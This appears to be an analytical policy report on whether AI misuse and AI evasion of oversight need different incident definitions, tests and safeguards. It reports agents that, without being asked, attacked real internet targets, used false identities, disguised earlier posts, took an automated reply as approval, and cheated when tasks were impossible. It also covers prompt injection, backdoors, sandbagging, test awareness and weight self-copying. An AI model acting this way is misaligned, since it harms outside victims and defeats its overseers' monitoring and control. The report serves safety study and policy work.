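In the second case, the agent opens a web page about waiting times. An attacker has hidden instructions in the page for AI agents to enter the server and copy the records, and the agent follows them. Because an adversary wanted this, even though the economist and her company did not, the agencies treat the action as instructed and do not count the break-in as a control incident.

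In the third situation, an attacker secretly trained the model months earlier to steal medical records whenever it gets into a hospital's network. Security specialists call this a backdoor. The attacker sends no message on the day of the break-in, and the agent's logs may look identical to those in the first situation. The agencies still treat the action as instructed, presumably because the attacker in effect gave the order by altering the model.

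The footnote on this point specifies an "intentionally backdoored model". OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, but this was unintentional, so an agent that cheats as a result is still acting without instructions.

The agencies write that hijacked actions are not the "primary cause" of a control incident, which seems to allow for mixed cases. If a hijacked agent copies records as the attacker wanted and then deletes its own logs without being told to, the deletion could itself be a control incident.

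### Misuse and malfunction at the May workshop

Leaving out hijacked agents makes more sense given NIST's other plans. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May 2026, lists prompt injection and tampering with training data as attacks on AI and proposes to cover them by updating ordinary cybersecurity guidance. The second and third situations would fall under that guidance.

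Raunak and Cihon group misuse and malfunction in another workstream. Their examples of misuse include a criminal who gets help with a bioweapon and a state that uses many accounts to run cyberattacks. Their examples of malfunction include a model that makes things up, encourages a user's delusions or games its scoring. These cases have little in common except that AI contributed to harm and nobody compromised the AI system's own security. A plan for handling the bioweapon case would be of little use when a model encourages delusions.

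NIST's earlier guidance on managing misuse dealt with people who deliberately use models to cause harm. The workshop considered misuse alongside malfunction, and the October practices separate the two again by covering only uninstructed actions. The October definition is also broader than the malfunction category in one respect. It could cover an agent that escapes its sandbox and hurts nobody, which the working definition from May would exclude because it requires an incident to have caused harm.

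Other speakers at the workshop sorted incidents differently. In-Q-Tel (2026), a nonprofit investor that works with American intelligence agencies, divided them into intentional and unintentional. It listed backdoors as intentional and unauthorised decisions by an AI system as unintentional, a division close to the one in the October definition. Sean McGregor used three groups: accidents, security incidents and misuse. But he argued that misuse becomes a security incident when a developer's hosted model serves a request it is supposed to refuse. On this view, the hospital break-in that the criminal ordered is a security incident for the developer if he jailbroke its model, but only misuse if he used an open model that refuses nothing.

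NIST has not finished its work on misuse, and the road map it published after the workshop sets no deadlines, according to MeriTalk. Federal advice on responding to incidents is therefore further along for agents that act unprompted than for people who misuse agents.

### What the ten practices ask for

National Law Review summarises all ten practices, which cover five stages:

| Stage | Main recommendations |
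|---|---|
| Prepare | Give agents only the access they need, restrict their use of networks, rehearse incidents, and assess the risks before a run begins |
| Detect | Monitor the model, the software around it, its computer and the network, and keep agents away from the monitors and logs |
| Respond | Save the evidence, stop the agents involved, pause similar ones, and cancel any passwords or keys they obtained |
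| Recover | Rebuild from clean copies, and check that the improved controls would have caught the incident |
| Report | Tell those affected, meet legal duties, share further details with NIST and the NSA, and publish what is appropriate |

Much of this is ordinary computer security. A Russian trade report, *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), observes that the agencies combined existing methods into a checklist and proposed no fundamentally new ones. The less ordinary recommendations address the possibility that an agent may work against the people who run it. The agencies advise companies to expect agents to find and exploit security flaws frequently, to assume that anything an agent writes might contain an attack on the software monitoring it, and to plant "canaries", traps that raise an alarm if an agent reaches somewhere it shouldn't.

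The agencies are also cautious about using AI to supervise AI. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* reports that they recommend using several monitoring models, ideally from different families, so that one can catch another's errors. During an investigation, they recommend that people verify the key facts and that models from outside the agent's family check the rest. METR's investigators at OpenAI had to rely heavily on one of the models involved in the attack they were studying. According to Johnson, METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers now rely almost entirely on AI to monitor their models during tests because there is far too much data for people to read.

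Recovery is more complicated when an incident happens during training, because the model may learn from whatever the company does next. If a company trains its agents on the incident and penalises only those that the monitor caught, the model might learn to avoid the monitor instead of respecting the limit. The agencies therefore recommend "training-safe recovery", which should neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect.

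Senior leaders should approve the risks before a run starts or resumes, and independent auditors should examine the controls. Johnson reports that critics already think OpenAI and Anthropic rely too much on a few small research organisations for this work, and would prefer established security firms. None of the ten practices covers screening users or refusing harmful requests, the usual defences against misuse.

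The practices are not legal requirements, but National Law Review's summary predicts that they will become the benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. In a negligence case, a victim could then ask why the company had let its agents reach the whole internet when three federal agencies had advised limiting them to a short list of approved addresses.

### Objections to the definition

In an article sponsored by BeyondTrust, one of the company's own experts objected that the exclusion of hijacked agents is difficult to apply. As Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises the argument, nobody usually knows what the agent intended when an incident happens. Investigators have only an identity, its permissions and a record of its actions, so they should first ask whose credentials the agent used. BeyondTrust sells identity security, which controls who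 or what can use a computer system, and its products help answer that question.

According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, NIST's report on the May workshop found that ordinary monitoring may miss both prompt injection and unauthorised actions by agents, and that investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident because AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions. In July, Hugging Face couldn't tell whether anyone had sent the agents that were attacking it.

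The practices overcome most of this objection because the first steps don't depend on the cause. The economist's company can stop its agent, cancel the agent's credentials and save the logs without knowing who, if anyone, gave the order. The logs may later show that the agent read hidden instructions on a web page, but they are much less likely to reveal a backdoor. The agencies also recommend saving the model's weights, but investigators can't simply read an instruction from them.

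The cause matters more when a company decides what to report. The agencies want voluntary reports to focus on what the agent did without permission and why, but a company may not know the cause for weeks. The label it chooses can also affect who hears about the incident. Keeper Security, another vendor, claims in Global Security Mag's *Der von OpenAI nicht offengelegte Vorfall mit Agenten ist ein Zugangsproblem* that OpenAI first classified one incident as misalignment rather than as a security matter, and that the public therefore learned of it only when researchers published their findings.

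An earlier paper, *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), avoids the problem by defining incidents without regard to their cause. A developer would first have to argue that its system doesn't threaten national security, and an incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that argument. The developer would have to notify the government within 24 hours of discovering one. If it had claimed that its agent could not break out of its restrictions, it would have to report an escape whether the agent was hijacked, backdoored or acting by itself. However, the government might not learn from these reports which of these problems is becoming more common.

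The Eurasia Review article defends the separate category and suggests a compromise, a short standard record that separates observed behaviour from theories about the agent's intent. A company could then report the facts early and add the cause when it knows more. The agencies have not published a common form of this kind.

Ariel Parnes, the Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar, instead objects to the exclusion of hijacked agents and thinks the practices neglect identity security. The second objection seems weak, since the agencies recommend limiting each agent's access and cancelling its credentials after an incident. BeyondTrust's expert considers identity the strongest part of the document, although the word rarely appears.

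Parnes's main complaint, that the practices leave outside victims exposed, is partly unfair. The agencies ask companies to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if it only passed through them on the way to its target, and to share timelines and transcripts with the victims' own investigators. They also ask companies to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents.

But the hospital can use that channel only if it knows whose agent broke in, and Hugging Face took a week to find out. Notification is also voluntary, so a company that waited months, as Parnes says OpenAI did with Australia, would face no penalty under the practices. The agencies wrote the practices for organisations that run agents, so the hospital would still need its own plan for recognising an agent's intrusion and restoring its booking system.

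## Whether the two risks need different tests and safeguards

Misuse and evasion of oversight need different tests, though they can share many safeguards. The danger of misuse by a criminal depends on what a model adds to the criminal's abilities and whether the criminal can get access to it. Testing for evasion requires examining what the model does when nobody has asked for anything harmful, and that behavior can matter long before release.

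In the hospital example, testers assessing the break-in the criminal ordered would want to know whether he could have managed it without the agent. If he could have done it in an afternoon with free hacking tools, the agent added little. This comparison doesn't apply to the break-in nobody requested, because the economist never wanted to enter the server. Testers can only give an agent her request many times and count how often it breaks in.

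*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends different research for each risk. For biological and chemical weapons, it calls for "uplift studies", which measure how much a model increases a would-be attacker's capabilities. For loss of control, it prioritizes tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested.

### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

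The largest public uplift trial of this kind took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use frontier AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The participants received safety training, but nobody taught them laboratory skills or told them which materials to use.

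The core sequence consisted of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed it. Chance could easily explain a difference that small.

In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also completed each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made success slightly less likely or considerably more likely.

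The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

This result is not very reassuring. Only nine people finished the core sequence, too few for the trial to detect a moderate effect on it, and the models are more than a year old. But models of that generation already outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks and still gave novices little measurable help in the lab. High scores on newer benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of what a novice could do with a newer model, and another trial would be better.

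The developers' safety filters were off, so the trial measured what a person might get from a model after bypassing them. The danger from a public product also depends on how hard the filters are to bypass. The trial provides no evidence about evasion of oversight, because the researchers measured people's performance. Anything a model did unasked would have changed the score only if it ruined a participant's cells.

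### Unasked attacks in British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has produced some of the clearest evidence about evasion, partly by accident. In July 2026, it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, when agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions on the real internet and says the runs covered seven models.

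The overall rate of about 8% doesn't describe any of the seven models well. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. The Mythos 5 runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the software platform GitHub that later agents found and used.

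Most of the activity came from the agent that used false identities to promote malicious code to an open-source project. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also tried to get real people, or their AI coding tools, to run files it sent them.

The agent was trying to solve the exercise. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led agents to believe they couldn't solve it within the rules, which may have pushed them towards stranger methods. But AISI reports that some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed. AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to stay off the wider internet. OpenAI adds that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and listed several systems as out of scope. The agents therefore had a boundary but no explicit ban on what they did.

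AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure what a capable human attacker could do with the models. Both choices make sense in a misuse test, but together they gave the agents the means to attack strangers. OpenAI's hacking test had gone wrong in a similar way earlier that month, except that its agents had to break out first.

In September, AISI deliberately tested for this behaviour in a simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people use. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Nobody had asked for these attacks. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally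 completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked. An operator would want an agent to ask, so Astra behaved better than they did in this respect, even though it completed more attacks. A careless "use your judgement" from a real supervisor might have had the same result.

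### What the rates depend on

Four tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show how much the results depend on the set-up. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports the first result below, which comes from AISI's earlier review of cheating in its cyber tests. The last result comes from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra.

| Test in 2026 | What counted | Result for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber capability tests | Trying any out-of-scope or prohibited step towards the goal | 12.6% of tests |
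| AISI's July exercise | Unsanctioned action on the real internet | 1 of 35 runs |
| AISI's September simulation | A completed supply-chain attack | 6.3% of runs |
| OpenAI's test with hard or impossible tasks | Going beyond the permitted targets | 48% of cases |

A model has more reason to cheat when its task is impossible, and more models will attempt a prohibited step than complete a whole attack, so none of these rates is the "true" one.

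The models rank in opposite orders on the last two tests. Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's simulation, but never left its permitted targets in OpenAI's test. Missing safeguards don't explain the difference, since OpenAI also left out the ones it uses in its products. One possible reason is that OpenAI's test resembled the Hugging Face intrusion, and Astra may have learned to avoid that kind of attack without learning to respect limits in general. A regulator who saw only one of these tests would have misjudged at least some of Astra's behaviour.

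The model's awareness of being tested is another problem, and Help Net Security reports that AISI considered it the main limitation of the September results. A model that suspects a test might behave better than it otherwise would, or it might attack more freely because it thinks nothing is real, as Claude apparently did during Anthropic's hacking exercises. AISI still doesn't know for certain when the agents in July understood that they were dealing with real people.

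It is hard to keep a capable agent from working out where it is. In April 2026, AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to hide its surroundings. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

In a test for evasion, a good result is also harder to interpret than a bad one. One successful break-in proves that a model can break in, but a hundred runs without an unasked break-in don't prove that it never will. By the usual rule of thumb, which divides three by the number of runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, or 30,000 break-ins in a million similar tasks. Not all real tasks will be similar to the tested ones, so even that limit may not apply to them.

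Testers can deal with some of this by varying the task, the instructions and the opportunity to misbehave, then publishing the results for each variation, because a single percentage is not much use without them.

### Predicting loss of control from separate factors

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, a study from November 2026, tries to work around the shortage of real cases. It divides the risk of loss of control into three factors: a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. The researchers measured these in 13 models with 29 sets of tasks and multiplied the three scores, so halving any one would halve the overall score. Overall scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17.

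The researchers compared these scores with the models' behaviour in 400 simulated cases. They counted a failure only when an agent achieved a harmful aim and the model monitoring it, GPT-4.1, did not detect this. Across the 13 models, the correlation between score and average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. For individual models in individual scenarios, it was 0.57. The score is therefore better at identifying risky models than at predicting where a given model will fail. Because the sample is small, the true correlation across models could be anywhere between about 0.54 and 0.95, by a standard calculation.

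Capability alone did not explain the differences between models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but GPT-5.2 failed much less often. A developer that tested only capability would have missed this difference. The finding suggests that company thresholds based only on capability need a separate measure of propensity.

The simulated cases are weaker evidence of what agents do without being told to. In the study's published example of hidden wrongdoing, the instructions told the agent to save malicious code in a concealed folder before deleting the original, so an agent that did this was following an order. In another example, an agent shut down its competitors on a shared computer, but its instructions had described direct shutdowns as a normal way to compete. The failure rates therefore partly measure how willingly a model follows bad instructions, which is closer to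 misuse.

Multiplying the scores also assumes that a model with almost no misaligned motive poses almost no risk. The AISI and OpenAI agents appear to have had no goal beyond finishing their tasks. The framework's category for exploring beyond the assigned scope is called curiosity, and most models scored fairly low on it. If that category best fits the 2026 incidents, the overall score may understate the danger of an agent that is merely determined to pass.

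### The case for treating the risks together

There are good arguments against separating the two risks, the simplest being that they depend on the same capabilities. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took over the research part of the network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical run of the newest model lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168.

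At that price, an attacker would not need much money. An agent that decided to break into a network without being asked could use the same techniques, so it would be wasteful to have two teams build separate versions of Zero Energy, one for each risk.

The result is limited as evidence about either risk. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had also told the models to attack, so their success doesn't show whether they would do so without being told. According to Help Net Security, AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Testing for misuse would require comparing people with and without the model, while testing for evasion would require giving the agent some other job in which it could still reach the network.

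Another argument is that a model can spoil both kinds of test. If it recognises a test and deliberately performs badly, its developer will underestimate what a criminal could do with it. GPT-6 Astra has underperformed in tests undetected, although only when OpenAI told it to. Even in an uplift trial, a model might guess that it was being tested because 77 novices all wanted to grow the same cells. It could then give them poor advice, which the researchers would struggle to distinguish from ordinary mistakes. Nothing suggests that this happened in 2025, but misuse testers can't leave the problem to colleagues who work on evasion.

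Securing a model's weights also helps with both risks. Someone who steals the weights can remove the model's refusals and run it without the developer's filters and account checks. A model that copies its own weights to another computer escapes the developer's monitoring. OpenAI encrypts Astra's saved copies, which guards against both theft and self-copying.

The overlap is limited, though. A thief usually starts outside the company, while the model is already running on the company's servers and may need access to its own weights to work. Storing weights more securely also would not have protected Hugging Face from agents that apparently never moved their weights.

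OpenAI reached a reasonable compromise for Astra by setting one threshold for hacking skill and using separate safeguards against malicious users and the model itself. The capability test shows whether there is a serious problem but not which safeguards will work, because a defence against malicious users may do nothing against the model itself, and vice versa.

### What each safeguard does

| Safeguard | Against misuse | Against evasion of oversight |
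|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | Stops users who can't jailbreak it | Little help, because the user's request is harmless |
| Checking users and limiting access | Keeps the model away from many criminals | Little help, because the user may be honest or there may be no users yet |
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | Leaves less for a criminal to extract | Helps only if the model would need that material |
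| Filters that block harmful activity | Catch some requests that the model fails to refuse | May catch an unasked attack if it resembles an ordered one |
| Training the model to stay within its task | Little help, because the task itself is harmful | Reduces the tendency to exceed limits |
| Asking the user to approve risky actions | No help if the user is the criminal | Helps if the user understands the action |
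| Limiting an agent's permissions and network access | Limits what a user can do through the developer's service | Limits what the agent can reach |
| Isolation during training and testing | Helps against dishonest staff, but not customers | Contains an agent before release |
| Monitoring by someone who can stop the agent | Finds abusive users | Finds agents that leave their task |
| Secure storage of model weights | Makes theft harder | Makes it harder for a model to copy itself out |

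Developers build filters to prevent misuse, but a filter that recognises malicious code can block it whether the user or the model initiated the attack. AISI switched off Astra's cyber filters for the September test, and Astra then carried out the kind of attack they are meant to block. Filters are less useful when the unauthorised act looks ordinary, such as sending a file or opening an account. Testers also tend to switch filters off when they measure dangerous capabilities, so some of the riskiest tests run without this protection.

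Monitoring can also be used against both risks, but the monitor has to check for different things. It might find a criminal by comparing requests across many accounts, whereas finding an agent that has exceeded its task requires a record of what the task was. The economist's agent might send normal commands to the hospital's server, and a monitor could recognise them as a break-in only if it had access to her company's rule restricting the agent to public web pages.

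The behavioural study gives a rough idea of how much two of these measures can achieve. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B, which had failed in 32% of their simulated cases, against the motives on which it had scored worst. The failure rate fell to 25%, with hardly any loss of general ability. Without this training, telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect lowered the rate only to 30%. With both measures, the rate was 22%. The researchers did not try to reduce the model's dangerous capabilities, because this would have made it less useful for legitimate work.

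A company that wants to sell a good coding agent has to accept that the agent will have some hacking skill. To limit misuse, the company can keep that skill from some users. It can also train the agent not to hack unless asked, but that is a separate task, and success at one is no evidence of success at the other.

### Duties before and after release

Developers also need to address the two risks at different times. Outsiders generally need access to a model before they can misuse it, so release is the natural deadline for uplift studies and jailbreak tests. To guard against evasion of oversight, developers need isolation, monitoring and a plan for stopping an agent before the first training run that gives it tools, when nobody yet knows how the finished model will behave.

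AISI came to a similar view after its own incident, which involved configurations that were not on sale. It warned that harm can come from capable agents used in internal research as well as from people who misuse public models.

Some work on misuse also has to start early. A developer can remove dangerous biology from the training data only before training on it. AISI found in October 2026 that this filtering was effective for open-weight protein models, which anyone can download, but that further training might undo it. Developers also have to protect model weights from theft as soon as they are worth stealing.

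The release decision is especially important for open-weight models because almost everything the developer can do about either risk has to happen before release. Afterwards, the developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded, ban an abusive user or insist that someone monitor an agent. According to the Singapore Consensus, estimates put open-weight models between 3 and 12 months behind the best closed models.

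With closed models, both sets of duties continue after release. New jailbreaks appear, and customers connect agents to systems that testers didn't consider. Giving the same model better tools or more time to work can also make it more dangerous without changing its weights, so a company that does either has reason to repeat the relevant tests.

Rules should therefore require separate evidence on misuse and evasion. For misuse, a developer should report how much its model adds to what realistic attackers can already do, and how well its safeguards keep attackers from getting that help. For evasion, it should report how often the model exceeds its limits without being asked to, under what conditions, and whether the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested. A strong result on one risk should not make up for a missing result on the other. Developers should have to prepare for evasion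 from the start of training, and to control customers' access from release at the latest.

Most of the remaining work can be shared. One hacking test can provide evidence of capability for both assessments. The same team can secure the weights, limit network access and respond to incidents, as long as someone has checked that the measures work against both an outsider and the model. The steps of risk management also don't depend on the type of risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists them as planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, and the European code already puts all its risks through one process.

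Misuse tests need particular care, because they often combine a capable agent, a difficult target and weakened safeguards. In July, AISI's general security monitoring detected the unusual traffic, but nobody had built a monitor to follow that exercise as it ran. AISI is now adding one, and will require testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. Any organisation that tests models for misuse, including a government, should have to plan for evasion during the test.

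## Whether risks should be sorted by who causes them

Asking whether a person or a model started the harm helps a developer choose safeguards. It is less helpful for judging how bad an event was, and it can distract from the company that built the model and the competition it faces. Expert groups have classified AI risks in several other ways, and some people doubt that the evidence justifies a separate category for models that undermine human control.

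### How expert groups classify the risks

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues sort risks into three categories. Malicious use covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. The malfunctions category covers unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks include effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions, which can result from the widespread use of AI even if nobody misuses a system and no system fails.

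Some risks don't fit clearly into one category. Bengio and colleagues discuss prompt injection in their chapter on unreliable systems, although an attacker causes it. They also count loss of control as a malfunction, even when people direct an AI system to undermine human control. This does little harm in a scientific report, because readers can follow the cross-references. It would matter more if a government gave each category to a different office, since the office for malicious use might overlook both cases.

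The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member body that the UN General Assembly created in 2025, examined the Hugging Face intrusion in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (September 2026). According to the panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), loss of control means that humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. The Safety Report's definition is stricter, because it requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the panel, so he has worked with both definitions in the same year.

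Whether anyone has lost control yet depends on the definition. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell said in November that significant losses of control were already happening. His example was OpenAI's agents taking over a large part of the company's own computing infrastructure. This fits the panel's definition fairly well, since the agents ignored OpenAI's limits for days before the company stopped them. It doesn't fit the Safety Report's definition, because OpenAI regained control without extreme cost. The panel is more cautious than Russell and presents the incident as a warning about one possible route to loss of control.

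In the panel's announcement, Bengio says that a misaligned goal, enough skill to pursue it and conditions that allowed it to be pursued coincided in the summer of 2026. The Safety Report lists much the same three factors. Only the misaligned goal distinguishes the two hospital break-ins, since the criminal's agent needed the same skill and route to the server.

The panel also separates misalignment from ordinary error, which the Safety Report combines under "malfunctions." Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's explanation that more competence often helps when a system gives a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge, but can make the problem worse when a capable system pursues a goal that conflicts with its user's intentions. A more skilled agent would make fewer mistakes in the economist's table, but it might find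 more ways into the hospital's server. This is a good reason to treat loss of control separately from other malfunctions.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., Apollo Research, 2025) grades loss of control by how severe it is and how hard it is to stop. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 concrete scenarios and compared them on both criteria, using economic impact as a rough substitute for each. One degree on the scale, "Deviation", covers anything below the level of economic damage at which the US government treats an event as national. Apollo wants the law to impose different duties for each degree, so that officials neither overreact to small failures nor underprepare for large ones.

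The Hugging Face intrusion would almost certainly count as a deviation, because Hugging Face ended it within three days and the known damage was limited. But a scale based on damage gives little weight to how an event happened, and an attack by hundreds of cooperating agents is more alarming than an ordinary software failure that does the same damage.

At its most severe end, the scale also leaves out scenarios in which people survive but lose their power to AI systems, because Apollo considered them too uncertain. Its example of strict loss of control is human extinction.

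### Competition and other structural causes

In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that people usually divide these risks into accidents and misuse. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, either a system misbehaving or a person abusing it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted more attention to structural causes, the incentives and circumstances that make such a step likely. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, has also objected that the split hides causes such as competition.

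Suppose the developer of the economist's agent knew that it sometimes broke into servers, but released it anyway because a competitor was about to release a similar one. Calling the hospital break-in an "accident" would be misleading, since the developer had accepted the risk. Calling it "evasion of oversight" would still be accurate, but would lead investigators to focus on the agent's training when a rule that held back both companies might do more good.

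Some evidence suggests that competition matters in this way. Bengio and colleagues note that companies may face pressure to reduce safeguards, such as limits on an agent's permissions, when these are costly or slow to develop. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its safeguards in some circumstances if a competitor has weaker ones. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all called for slower development in 2026. If they meant it, competition is a plausible reason they didn't slow down by themselves. The article also mentions scepticism about why they had suddenly agreed.

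The usual reply to this objection is to add a category. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper has "structural risks" alongside misuse, misalignment and mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues have separate categories for an AI race and for organisational risks, in addition to malicious use and rogue AIs. The Safety Report's systemic risks are a partial equivalent, though that category focuses on jobs and human autonomy and not on competition between developers. (The European code, confusingly, calls all four of its main risks "systemic", including cyberattacks and weapons.)

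A separate category for structural risks works well for harms with no obvious trigger, such as a gradual loss of jobs. It works less well for competition, which can make both misuse and evasion of oversight more likely. If a government treats competition only as a structural risk, people investigating an incident such as a hospital break-in may never ask whether competition led the developer to rush.

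Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, offers an alternative that avoids this problem. Each risk gets a description on seven dimensions:

- whether anyone intended the harm
- whether the model succeeded at something harmful or failed at something useful
- whether the source was a human, an AI system or both
- whether one agent was involved or several
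- whether the causes form a simple chain or interact in complicated ways
- whether the harm reaches outsiders
- whether the harm is a direct effect or follows from an earlier one

The two hospital break-ins would differ on the first and third dimensions and match on the other five, but the differences can still matter. Chin recommends checking customers' identities and disrupting malicious use to address intentional harm, and improving accountability and the analysis of failures to address unintentional harm.

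Seven dimensions would be cumbersome in a law, and they don't eliminate difficult choices. Chin describes weapons risk as intentional, for example, whereas the European code includes accidents involving dangerous materials. The approach seems better suited to a form for recording incidents. An investigator could note that the agent started the break-in and, separately, that commercial pressure had led the developer to release it early.

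### How organisations lose control

Researchers in systems safety, a field that studies accidents in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, also think looking for one culprit is a mistake. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* describes safety as keeping a whole system within certain limits. A system can exceed those limits even when every part works as its designers intended.

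Suppose the economist's company reviews its agent's activity every morning, and its network team then allows access to a hospital website because another department needs it. Both decisions are reasonable, but together they let the agent reach the hospital's website at night, when nobody is watching. The agent may still cross a limit by itself, but the company has also lost some control because of how it organised its work.

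Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied this approach to a coding agent that an AI company uses internally. They drew on public safety frameworks, laws and research to model an imaginary company with reasonable safeguards, including activity logs, automated monitoring, restrictions on some agents, and human review of agent-written code. They asked whether people could still lose the ability to limit, check, undo or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

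First they treated the public documents as an engineering design and looked for missing parts. They identified about 50 points on which the design was incomplete or inconsistent. The documents described technical controls in some detail but were much vaguer about who was in charge of them. Four tasks had no named person or team responsible:

- keeping the rules on the agent's access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risks and preparing the quarterly summaries
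- pausing, restricting or redirecting the agent
- reporting incidents

Assessing catastrophic risks and preparing the summaries are legal duties in California, so outsiders would expect to be able to check who performs them.

The documents described which controls enforced the rules on access, commands and sandboxing, but not who wrote those rules. Reviewers checked each code change individually, so a company could grant a hundred small exceptions, each sensible, without anyone noticing that the agent could now reach almost everything. The documents gave someone the authority to expand the agent's use temporarily before an audit, but named nobody who could reduce it.

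Carlucci and colleagues then looked at how working safeguards could fail in practice. They noted a 30-minute lag in monitoring, during which an agent making one change per second could make 1,800 changes, so a correct instruction to stop it might come too late. Ordinary variations in daily work could also gradually make safeguards less accurate and less independent of one another.

The study doesn't show that any real company has these weaknesses. A company may have made someone responsible for pausing agents without saying so publicly. The researchers say that other analysts would probably produce a different list of hazards, and they had no data on how often these weaknesses lead to incidents.

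The incident at OpenAI strengthens the general argument, however, because staff noticed warning signs in May and June and the tests continued. In its brief, as quoted by Common Dreams, the UN panel found failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and the response. In its announcement, the panel calls neglected cybersecurity the "default interpretation and immediate lesson" of the incident.

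Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) support the argument about blame in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, where they warn that investigating the model instead of management's decisions could help a company defend itself. However, organisational failures mostly explain why nobody stopped the agents in time. They fully explain why the agents tried to break out only where the company's training choices encouraged it. Better isolation might have protected Hugging Face but still left OpenAI with a model that looked for ways around its limits.

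The same organisational failures can help a criminal. If nobody is responsible for suspending accounts, an abusive customer may keep using a model for weeks. Systems-safety analysis is therefore relevant to both risks, and Carlucci and colleagues recommend using it together with tests of the model. The 2025 STAMP/STPA study does not attempt to solve alignment.

### Doubts about the evidence

Some researchers have doubted that a category such as evasion of oversight would cover much. Before the incidents of 2026, this was reasonable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* conceded that, unlike for malicious use, there was not yet hard evidence of the potential for loss of control. It still found experimental or real-world examples of all seven warning signs it proposed, including deception and the unauthorised acquisition of resources. Both can be true, because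 a model can deceive someone without coming close to escaping human control.

In 2025, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute criticised the evidence for "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developer doesn't share. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp*, compared research on scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes, when researchers often read too much into striking anecdotes and attributed human abilities to the animals. The institute's researchers argued that work on scheming had similar weaknesses, including missing control conditions and the lack of a clear theory about what would count as scheming. They also objected to describing models as if they had human beliefs and desires.

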